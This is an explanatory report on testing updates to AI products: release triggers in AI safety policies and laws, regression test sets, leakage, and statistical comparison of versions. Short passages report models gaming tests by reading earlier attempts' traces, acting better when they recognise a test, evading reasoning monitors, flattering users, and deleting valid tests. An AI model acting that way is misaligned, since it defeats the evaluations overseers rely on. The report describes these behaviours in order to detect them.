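The maker has to commit to a standard before it sees the results, and somebody outside the company has to agree to it. If that standard is 90 per cent, the maker can't decide afterwards that 88 per cent is close enough. Under the AI companies' policies, by contrast, the developer decides whether a change is "significant" or "material" when it already has a new version it wants to release.

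The standard also needs a fixed point of comparison. If a plan let each monthly update score one percentage point below the previous version, the software could be 12 points worse after a year without ever failing a test. In the example, the maker avoids this by comparing every new version with the one the FDA authorised.

A complete plan for a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to write. Caption Guidance has one task, and specialists can judge whether it succeeded. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and retraining it for one can affect the others. A plan that relied on Anthropic's internal tests would have allowed the company's harmful limit on the length of Claude Code's messages.

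The approach fits narrower AI products better. The developer of the housing association's assistant could state in advance that it will retrain the assistant's tone each month and release each new version only if staff have to correct no more drafts than they did with the version that passed the full test. The developer could also add a test of whether the assistant gives in to tenants who are wrong about their rent. Letting the assistant send emails would fall outside the plan.

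### Three changes under each regime

The table compares how the regimes would treat three hypothetical changes that a developer makes in sequence to a general-purpose model: a new system prompt that makes answers more direct, further post-training that raises coding scores by a few points, and a larger base model that produces a clearly more capable successor. It uses the most natural reading of each regime, though a developer's lawyers might read the vaguer terms differently. The last row assumes that the product is a medical device.

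| Regime | New system prompt | Further post-training | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Nothing before the next Risk Report | Separate analysis only if "significantly more capable" | Separate analysis on release |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No specific trigger | Small check; full assessment if both conditions hold | Full assessment before external release |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Nothing, unless earlier reports no longer apply | Applies if a new danger level is plausible | Applies |
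| EU code | New assessment only if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Same test; any new assessment comes before release | Full assessment and report |
| SB 53 | Probably nothing | Depends on the developer's own definition | New transparency report |
| FDA plan | Planned test, if the plan lists the change | Planned test, if the plan lists the change | Probably a new submission |

The policies and laws have mostly similar rules for a larger base model, which is the change a developer is least likely to overlook. Their rules differ most for post-training. Of the three companies, only Google describes a regular check after a training run, while Anthropic's duty depends on a judgement about the result. Under SB 53, two developers could make the same change and only one might have to publish a report.

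Suppose the post-training also makes the model more willing to help with dangerous requests, but no more capable. If this change undermined the developer's case for accepting the risks, the EU code would require the developer to reassess the model. Anthropic's and Google's capability triggers would not apply. A test for greater capability could also have missed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

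None of the AI policies or laws requires a routine check of a new system prompt, although altered prompts caused several of Grok's failures on X and one of the Claude Code faults. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic's engineers promised more than the company's safety policy requires, saying they would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. They did this to protect the product's quality, but the same routine could include tests for dangerous behaviour.

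There is a similar gap for filters. Anthropic's policy requires the company to keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. The company should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. So if it loosened a filter, the public might not learn of the change until months later.

### How strict a trigger should be

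The best argument for light triggers is Anthropic's experience with a stricter one. The first version of its policy required evaluations every three months. In a review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round three days late and said the delay had improved the evaluations by giving staff more time to draw out what the model could do. The company then lengthened the interval to six months. It found that the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

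Anthropic benefits from lighter duties, so its account is not neutral. But a full assessment is too much work for any company to repeat with every weekly change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as tests by outside organisations and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

A strict trigger can also make a product less safe. If a developer had to complete a full assessment before changing a filter, it would take longer to fix a known vulnerability. The developer might also save up small changes and release them together, which would make any new fault harder to trace.

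One argument for stricter triggers is that the current ones depend on the company's own judgement. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomed several of Google's latest changes but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic's policy has the same weakness, because the company itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable". Even if these judgements are honest, the people making them work for a company that wants to release the model.

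Light triggers also work only if the last full assessment left enough room for later improvements. Anthropic once planned for a sixfold margin between its current models and a dangerous level of capability. It dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin. If the size of the margin is unknown, a developer has less reason to assume that several small improvements will stay within it.

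Both sides make reasonable arguments about full assessments, but the argument for light triggers is much weaker when a test needs few resources. Google already runs a small check after post-training. It could add a few hundred dangerous requests to see whether the model still refuses them, and run the same set after changes to prompts and filters. A fall in refusals would lead to a fuller assessment, just as a rise in capability does now. A deadline like Anthropic's would still help catch faults that the small set missed.

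Developers could also borrow the FDA's idea of committing in advance, even without a regulator to approve the plan. Before its next release, Anthropic could publish the benchmark increase it would count as "significant", and Google could do the same for "material". SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they identify a substantial modification, and they could include the number there. Outsiders could then check whether a company had followed its own rule.

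## Building and maintaining a regression test set

An evaluator needs a set of regression tests quick enough to run on every update, because assessments of severe risks don't show whether an update has broken something ordinary. The set also needs upkeep, because old tasks become less useful as models improve and people use the product in new ways.

### What to put in the set

The first tests cover the functions that users rely on most. For the housing association's assistant, these might include quoting the right rent and keeping one tenant's details out of another's letter. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, taken from real failures and from checks staff already do by hand. That is enough while changes to the product have large effects, but a mature product needs more tasks to catch rarer faults.

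Fixed faults also belong in the set, since a later update can bring them back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests covering core tasks and past failures. These tests would run automatically after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks documents, and after major changes to the documents. A new factual error or a weakened refusal would count as a failure, but a change of wording would not.

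In an example from Anthropic's training material for developers, an insurer's instruction file includes a line instructing Claude not to copy whole requests or responses into the program's logs. An engineer deletes the line to shorten the file, because other safeguards already check for personal data. But those safeguards cover only fields labelled as personal, and an unlabelled field holds a customer's name and phone number. A regression test that checks the logs for whole responses catches the leak before the change goes live.

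Tests of a safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, should include cases where the model should show that behaviour and cases where it shouldn't. If a set contained only dangerous requests, a model that refused everything would get full marks. Anthropic also tested both kinds of case for web search in its Claude app, using questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

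Anthropic expects a regression set to have a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent, so that any fall signals a fault. But a general loss of ability barely changes the pass rate on easy tasks. In the logistic model that exam designers often use, a loss that cuts the pass rate on hard tasks from 50 to 38 per cent would cut the rate on easy tasks only from 99 to 98.4 per cent. The set therefore also needs tasks that the old version passes about half the time. Results on these tasks vary from run to run, so evaluators should look at their overall pass rate and not treat each failure as a fault.

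### Testing again at each gate

The Department of Defense's software manual divides the process of delivering code to users into stages separated by *control gates*, which are mandatory checks with explicit criteria. Regression tests are repeated before three of the gates. The first three columns below summarise the manual, and the last applies the same idea to AI.

| Stage | Other tests at this stage | Where the software goes next | Equivalent for an AI product |
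|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Tests of small pieces of code; demonstrations to users | Test environment | Run the set after each retraining or change of prompt |
| Test | Tests of the whole system and its links to other systems | Near-copy of the live system | Run it on the full product, with tools, memory and filters |
| Delivery | Tests under heavy load; acceptance tests by users | Live system | Run it through the public app, on the servers customers will use |

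Repeating the tests makes sense because the software's environment changes at each stage. Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025 affected only some servers, so testing the model on any others would have missed them.

The manual also states that testers should use help desk reports and "escaped defects", faults that earlier tests missed, to inform the testing of later increments. But it sets no minimum for how many old functions the regression tests must cover. A programme could use the same small set of tests at all three gates unless whoever approves its test plan objects.

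### The four datasets in the AI manual

The Department of Defense's AI manual separates the data that developers may learn from and the data that testers keep to themselves:

- *Training data* teach the model. Nobody may use them to judge how it performs in operation.
- *Validation data* come from the same population. Developers use them to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the settings that control training.
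- *Test data* measure the trained model. Developers and testers share them, so that both evaluate it in the same way.
- *Independent test data* have no example in common with the other three, and testers don't share them with developers. They reflect realistic operations and include unfamiliar examples, and they may include faulty inputs.

Without intending to cheat, developers can fit a model to a test they can see. Suppose they train ten versions that would each pass 80 per cent of tasks in the long run, and choose the one that scores best on a shared set of 100 tasks. If the results vary independently, the chosen version will typically score about 86 per cent on that set by luck, but it would score about 80 per cent on an independent set.

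The programme manager must work with the test organisations to appoint a "trusted agent", who helps build and maintain the test data. Testers must also have access to the training data, which lets them check that the independent test set doesn't overlap with it. Outside evaluators of commercial language models usually can't make this check, because developers seldom disclose their training data.

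The manual says the independent set should become more comprehensive over time, and that test plans should define how it will grow. A set written before a system enters service reflects what testers expected users to do, and users soon do things the testers didn't expect. The AI manual excludes generative AI, but the case for a withheld set is, if anything, stronger for models trained on much of the public internet.

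### A fixed core, a rotating part and a sealed part

Adding tasks to the test set makes it harder to compare versions. Suppose an old version passes 180 of 200 tasks, or 90 per cent. The evaluator then adds 50 tasks based on recent failures, and the new version passes 184 of the original tasks and 20 of the additions. Its overall score is 82 per cent, which looks like a decline, although it did better on the 200 tasks that both versions attempted. A fixed set would avoid this problem but would gradually stop resembling real use.

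Dividing the set into three parts deals with most of the conflict. The sizes here are only examples:

| Part | Tasks | Contents | Who sees it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 200 | Main functions, safety behaviours, past failures | Developers and evaluators | Once a year, under a new edition number |
| Rotating part | 100 | Recent complaints, new features, tasks at the edge of ability | Developers and evaluators | A quarter of it every three months |
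| Sealed part | 100 | Unpublished variants of tasks in the other two parts | Independent evaluators only | Whenever developers have seen a task |

Evaluators should report the three scores separately. When they revise the core, they should run one version of the product on both the old and new editions so that readers can compare scores across them. After a sealed test, they can tell developers which kind of task the product got worse at without revealing the questions.

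FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, has used a sealed part. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, its hardest section, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. If OpenAI had tuned the model to the visible problems, the model should have scored higher on those. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 20 sealed problems, only a very large gap can be detected.

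Even a fixed core of test problems sometimes needs corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems, which Epoch corrected in January 2026. In one case only the grading was wrong, so staff regraded the saved answers, which an evaluator who keeps only the scores can't do. In the other the question itself was wrong, so they ran it again on every model that had scored above 10 per cent.

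Letting a model rewrite the regression test set is risky. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examined how models updated tests for ordinary code after the code changed. Across 8,585 programs whose functionality had changed, the models added an average of 9.7 tests per program and dropped 8.8 previously valid ones. Some of those deletions may have been correct, but a person should approve each one.

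### Research on regression tests for language models

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested how well five OpenAI models could identify toxic comments. They treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update, and tried four prompts on two datasets: 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of model pair, prompt and dataset (58.8 per cent).

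Updates changed 10.9 per cent of the individual answers from right to wrong. At least one previously correct answer went wrong in 87.9 per cent of the updates that raised overall accuracy. A single newly failing item is therefore weak evidence that a version is worse, and Ma and colleagues recommend judging *slices*, or groups of related tasks. An overall score would have hidden that 90 per cent of the regressions in the GitHub data concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5 per cent of the set.

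The percentages are a poor guide to today's updates because the models date from 2022 and 2023, and several of the ten pairs were not consecutive releases. Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9 per cent, higher than any model in the study. Accuracy on that set mostly measured false alarms, although Ma and colleagues found similar results with F1, which also penalises missed cases.

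Slices usually require labels added by hand. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping for agents that fix software faults. It groups similar tasks that the old version either mostly passes or mostly fails. After an update, it runs a few tasks from each group, compares how the agent worked before and after the update, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have regressed. This ranking found regressed groups sooner than a random order did on every dataset and test budget. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the method needs detailed logs that outside evaluators often can't get.

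Agents' failures are also hard to reproduce, since the model's answers vary and the data that its tools read may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to record and replay an incident. Engineers run their new code only at chosen points and take everything else from the recording. In a trial, each of six recorded failures gave identical results in 20 full replays. The method would suit a fault like the one that made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning. However, a full replay doesn't call the model, so it can't show how a new model would behave.

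*AgentAssay* (2026) reviews several commonly used test tools and finds that they score the quality of answers at one moment but have no formal way to decide whether a new version has regressed.

### Grading free text

Language models can express a correct answer in many ways, and a strict grader may reject some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. Anthropic then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were corrected and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95 per cent.

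Evaluators can spot this problem by reading the failed answers and looking for ones that seem right. It helps to write tasks on which two experts would independently give the same verdict, and to prepare a reference answer that passes. Where possible, a program should check the result itself, for instance by looking for a flight booking in the database rather than relying on the agent's claim to have made one.

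For simple tasks, evaluators can check for a single action. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, give the example of an agent that should search the web when asked about the weather. They advise looser checks for complex tasks, which an agent may complete correctly in an unexpected way. They also run such tests in batches and track the pass rate, because a single run can be misleading.

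An update to an AI grader can shift scores, which evaluators can detect by regrading saved answers. To prevent such shifts, they should keep the grader at a fixed version. They should also keep a batch of answers that people have marked. If the developer withdraws the grader, evaluators can then choose a replacement that agrees with those marks and use it to regrade answers from the old version of the system being tested. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a health test that used the older GPT-5.4 to grade all the Claude models OpenAI compared.

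### Prompts and harnesses tuned to the old version

Developers tune a prompt to the current model, so it may work less well with the next one. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a prompt with detailed instructions scored 93.8 per cent on the online comments with text-davinci-003, and a shorter prompt with two examples scored 93.3. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the detailed prompt fell to 73.3 per cent and the shorter one to 82.0. A tester who used only the detailed prompt would have overestimated the unavoidable loss by about nine points.

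The harness can matter even more. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the standard harness and a nearly perfect score with a custom one.

If a new version does badly with the old prompt and harness but well with different ones, the old ones are probably the cause of the poor results. The evaluator should run the core tests with the prompt and harness that users will get on release day, to find out whether the release would harm users as it stands. The evaluator should then repeat the tests with a prompt and harness adapted to the new model, to find out whether those changes could prevent the harm.

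### Leakage and saturation

Leakage occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The usual sign is a high score on old tasks and a much lower one on new tasks of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test using 20 flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39 per cent on it.

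That gap may reflect difficulty as well as leakage. Some of the new flaws may not permit the attack that the test demands, so a perfect score may be impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 78.5 per cent to 5.5, or to 11.5 in a run where it hit fewer limits. To separate leakage from difficulty, an evaluator could give both sets to a model trained before either set of flaws became public. If that model did equally well on both, the sets would be about equally hard.

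Sealed tasks reduce the risk of leakage, but anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Evaluators should ask the developer to agree not to store them, an option OpenAI offers to eligible Astra customers. Answers can also leak during a test. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading traces of earlier attempts in the code's history. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the code, without the grading files.

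A test is *saturated* when models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure improvement. FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated in 14 months. The best score was about 5 per cent when the test launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems.

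The two scores come from different editions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public. These changes can't account for most of such a large rise, but they rule out an exact comparison.

A saturated test is still useful in the fixed core, where a large fall would signal a fault, but it can't show whether a new version has got worse at anything harder. A much harder test may not reveal a decline either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set models 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, and Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. If its successor solved none, the drop could easily be due to chance. When several versions in a row score near the top, the evaluator should refill the rotating part with tasks of intermediate difficulty.

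### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise a test from an implausible name, an unusually tidy set of files or a dilemma that no real user would present. It may then behave better than it would with a user. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one did, its safety score can rise even though its behaviour in real use is unchanged. This problem threatens safety tests more than tests of whether a program runs.

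One sign is that the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Evaluators should count these remarks for both versions, but the absence of remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. A better check is to write each safety task twice, once in the usual artificial form and once with the details and clutter of real work, with personal data removed. If the model behaves well only on the artificial version, evaluators should distrust the higher score and replace the artificial tasks.

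### From one complaint to a lasting test

Suppose a tenant writes angrily to the housing association that her rent should be £580 a month. The correct figure is £612. After an update, the assistant drafts a reply that apologises for overcharging her and promises a refund. A housing officer notices the mistake and complains. OpenAI had no test for this kind of flattery when it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the evaluator can now write one:

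1. The evaluator saves the letter, the rent record, the draft and the configuration.
2. The evaluator runs the letter 20 times on each version. The new version gives in to the tenant in seven drafts and the old version in none, so this is probably a regression.
3. A calm version of the same letter produces no false apologies, which suggests that the tenant's anger matters. The evaluator keeps the angry wording, replaces the personal details and confirms that the fault still appears.
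4. To pass, a draft must state £612 and must not admit an overcharge or offer a refund. A program checks the figure, and an AI grader at a fixed version checks the rest. Two housing officers separately mark 30 saved drafts to see whether the grader agrees with them.
5. The evaluator adds a matching letter from a tenant whom the association really has overcharged. Otherwise an assistant that rejected every complaint would pass.
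6. Both tests run on the faulty version and on the repaired one. The first test must fail on the faulty version, or it doesn't detect the fault.
7. The two letters go into the rotating part now and into the core at its next revision. New letters about deposits and service charges go into the sealed part, to show whether the developer has cured the flattery or only the mistake about rent.

Anthropic suggests measuring how long an incident takes to become a permanent test, and comparing the regressions that tests catch with those that appear in live use. If the association still learns of most regressions through complaints, its test set doesn't yet resemble the letters tenants send.

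## Measuring whether the new version is worse

A new version can score higher than the old one on the same tests and still fail at some things the old one could do. A small difference between the two scores, in either direction, may also be luck.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The old version passes 850 and the new one passes 860, so the score rises from 85 to 86 per cent. Matching the results item by item gives a fuller picture:

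| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 810 | 40 |
| **Old version fails** | 50 | 100 |

The new version passes 50 items that the old version failed, but it also has 40 *newly failing items*, which the old version passed, and the difference is the gain of 10. The old version passed 850 items, so on these results the update broke 4.7 per cent of what worked. People who relied on those 40 tasks do not benefit from the 50 newly passing ones.

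The score would also have risen by one point with 10 newly passing items and no newly failing ones, or with 150 newly passing and 140 newly failing. Customers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the two scores.

Research papers use the term "negative flips" for items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The measure goes back to *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an Amazon study of image classifiers. The researchers trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only its random starting values. Each copy classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but the two disagreed on 10.4 per cent. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5 per cent of the test images without changing the overall score. Replacing an early network, AlexNet, with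 a far more accurate one still caused new errors on 3 per cent.

Language models behave in much the same way. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compares successive open models fine-tuned on the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.74 per cent with Llama 1 to 72.91 per cent with Llama 2, but 10.27 per cent of all items went from right to wrong. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 24 to 33 per cent, while 8.5 per cent of all problems went from right to wrong. Llama 2 therefore failed about 35 per cent of the problems that Llama 1 had solved.

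Figures from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers divide the same count by different totals. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), for instance, adds a measure based on the new version's errors. For the 1,000-item example the main choices are:

| Newly failing items as a share of | Calculation | Result | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
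| All items | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% | Yan and colleagues; Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Items the old version passed | 40 / 850 | 4.7% | *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* |
| Items the new version fails | 40 / 140 | 29% | *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* |

The second figure is usually the most helpful to existing users, since it estimates how much of what they rely on will stop working. Evaluators should also publish the counts, so that readers can calculate the other figures.

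If the new version's failures were spread at random, we would expect 14 per cent of the 850 items, or 119, to newly fail. The actual number, 40, is about a third of that because two versions tend to fail the same items.

None of these measures includes the 100 items that both versions fail, but Echterhoff and colleagues argue that changes in the answers to those items matter too. If the housing assistant always leaves out the tenancy number, staff learn to add it. If the new version puts in a wrong number instead, both versions still fail the item, but the staff's habit of adding a missing number won't correct the wrong one.

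### Attempts to prevent newly failing items

A developer could avoid newly failing items altogether by releasing the old model again, but it is harder to correct the old model's wrong answers while keeping its right ones. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one more closely on the images that the old one had classified correctly. Newly failing images fell from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of the total, and the error rate hardly changed.

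Echterhoff and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained a small add-on for language models. For Llama 2 on HellaSwag, it cut newly failing items by 40 per cent. It also raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent, so part of that reduction reflects fewer errors overall. When the new model was already much better than the old one, as with Phi 2 on the same test, the add-on slightly increased the number of newly failing items.

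Preserving old behaviour can reduce the gains from an update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that when image classifiers learn new categories, protecting the old ones can weaken performance on the new ones. *No Universal Signal* tested a different remedy, sending the 10 per cent of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. Of the three updates it discusses in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. This remedy helps only when it fixes more errors than it introduces.

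These studies used image classifiers and fairly small open models. Outside evaluators of a commercial model don't have the access that the studies' training methods require, but they can still use the counting methods.

### Whether the difference is more than chance

The 1,000 items represent all the tasks users might bring, and a different 1,000 might have favoured the old version. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation, in which both versions are scored on the same items.

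The 910 items with the same result under both versions can't show which version is better, so only the other 90 count. If the versions are equally good, each of those 90 is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. In 90 tosses, the gap between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The gap here is 10, barely more than one standard deviation. McNemar's statistic is the square of that ratio:

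(50 − 40)² / (50 + 40) = 100 / 90 ≈ 1.1

If the two versions were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so 3.84 is the usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant. The value would be 1.1 or more about 29 per cent of the time, so chance alone could easily produce the one-point gain. With 90 changed items, the split would have to be at least 55 to 35 to pass the threshold.

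*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, uses a more cautious version that subtracts one from the gap before squaring. In this example it gives 0.9, and the conclusion is the same.

A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. The *standard error* is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary from one sample of items to another. For the paired comparison it is √90 / 1,000, or 0.95 percentage points. The unpaired formula adds the uncertainty of the two scores:

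√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The 95 per cent range for the true change runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.9 with pairing, and from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 4.1 without it. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would need about 2.8 times as many items to get the same precision.

This mistake tends to help a developer whose product has got worse, because it makes a real loss look like noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that the mistake overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2 when both versions score around 50 per cent and 10 per cent of items change. They also made a Llama model cheaper to run by storing some of its numbers less precisely, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. An unpaired comparison could not distinguish that loss from chance,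 but in a paired comparison, equally good models would produce such a result less than twice in 100,000 attempts.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which detects only a loss. Suppose 60 items newly fail and 40 newly pass. If the two versions were equally good, a loss at least that large would occur 2.8 per cent of the time, and a difference at least that large in either direction 5.7 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, only the one-sided test would flag the update. A one-sided test suits an evaluator who only needs to know whether to stop a release, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

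#### A result within chance can still be a regression

Failing to find a loss is weak evidence that there is none. If the new version were truly one percentage point worse, and 9 per cent of items had different results between versions, a one-sided test on 1,000 items would detect the loss only about 28 per cent of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80 per cent would take about 5,600 items.

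So it is better to decide first how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the test has ruled out a larger one. If the housing association can tolerate a loss of two points, the update in the example passes, because the largest loss in the paired range is 0.9 points. If it can tolerate only half a point, the evaluator needs to test more items before recommending the release, even though the score went up.

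Items whose results don't change between versions give no information about which version is better, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to change. They removed nearly half of one large benchmark and kept most of the items that did change. This makes sense for detecting a small general loss after a change to the serving software. It would be a bad way to choose the fixed core of a regression set, because an item that has passed for two years may test a function nobody wants to lose.

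All these calculations assume that items succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 1,000 items are 200 letters in five wordings each, and all five wordings always give the same result. The 90 items whose results changed then come from only 18 letters, ten with better results and eight with worse. McNemar's statistic falls from 1.1 to 0.2, because the evaluator has only 200 independent results, far less evidence than 1,000 independent items would give.

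The paired test also requires the result for every item, which developers seldom publish. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one score. Readers who have only the scores can therefore use the ordinary standard error as a rough estimate. In this example, the old version's standard error is 1.1 points, and the true paired standard error is 0.95.

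### How much changes without an update

A language model's answers vary even without an update, usually because the software picks each token partly at random. They can still vary with the randomness turned off, because computers round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. Kübler and colleagues report that test items change between pass and fail even after changes to the serving software that in theory don't affect the model's answers.

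An evaluator should compare two runs of the old version before comparing the old version with the new one. Suppose the old version always passes 800 of 1,000 test items, always fails 100, and passes each of the remaining 100 half the time. It will score about 850 on every run. But of the roughly 50 unstable items it passes on the first run, it will fail about 25 on the second, and it will pass about 25 others that it failed before. About 2.9 per cent of the items it passed on the first run will therefore appear to have broken, even though the system hasn't changed.

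Against that baseline, the update's 40 newly failing items are roughly 15 more than chance would produce, and that excess is uncertain. The earlier figure of 4.7 per cent is the correct share of results that changed, but it overstates how much worse the new version is.

To find out which of the 40 items have really regressed, the evaluator can run each one ten more times on both versions. That takes 800 runs, fewer than one more pass through the whole test. An item that passes all ten times on the old version and only twice on the new one has almost certainly regressed. This comparison should use only the fresh runs, because the evaluator chose these items for having failed once. The overall score should keep the original failures even if later attempts succeed, because replacing them would give the new version another chance at the items it failed without retesting the ones it passed.

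Rerunning only the newly failing items can't find regressions in items that passed the single run. An item whose chance of success falls from 100 to 60 per cent will still pass that run more often than not, and then it won't be rerun.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to measure both kinds of error by asking small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The method comes from clinical psychology, where it distinguishes real changes in patients from random variation in their test scores. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, with performance reliably better on 11.0 per cent of questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. When Cacioli compared these results with single runs, 83 of the 329 questions that appeared to change in single runs had not reliably changed. Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42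 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the real change. Cacioli counted a shift of two runs in ten as reliable on every question. But if a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs of the same version will differ by at least two about half the time. The paper's results for Llama are also inconsistent, since its percentages put reliable changes at 21 per cent of questions and its counts put them at 30 per cent. In a second comparison, Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 on 254 questions. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance alone could produce as many as 299 such declines.

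A law firm or a physics teacher choosing a version would learn more from the results in their own subject than from an average over all four subjects tested. Among questions whose results varied, Llama 3.1 improved in law, psychology and economics but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics, psychology and economics but got worse at law.

#### More runs or more items

Wang separates two sources of noise. One is the model's varying answers to the same question, which repeated runs average out. The other is the choice of questions, which only more questions can reduce. In paired comparisons on most of the benchmarks Wang examined, the varying answers added more noise than the choice of questions.

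Pairing and repetition work well together. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the results or averaging repeated runs lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

For a fixed number of runs, though, new items are better than repeats for measuring the average. Five thousand different letters would give a more precise comparison than 1,000 letters run five times each, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats are worthwhile mainly because good test items take a lot of work to write.

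#### Whether the product is right every time

Repeats also measure how consistently a model answers correctly, which the average doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 86 per cent, and the lowest of them scored 80.5 per cent.

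The researchers picked questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and nearly three quarters of the remaining errors involved reading images, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary office work. They compared different models rather than successive versions of one product, but an update could cause the same kind of gap.

Suppose the old version always fails the same 3 per cent of items and passes the rest, while the new version has a 3 per cent chance of failing each item. Both score 97 per cent, and McNemar's test on single runs would find no difference. But the old version gets 97 per cent of items right four times in a row, and the new one only 89 per cent. Staff could learn which letters the old version always got wrong and write those themselves, but with the new version they would have to check every draft.

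### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures, such as sending one tenant's medical details to another, matter even when they are very rare. A test that finds no such failures is reassuring only if it was large enough.

Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with no failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

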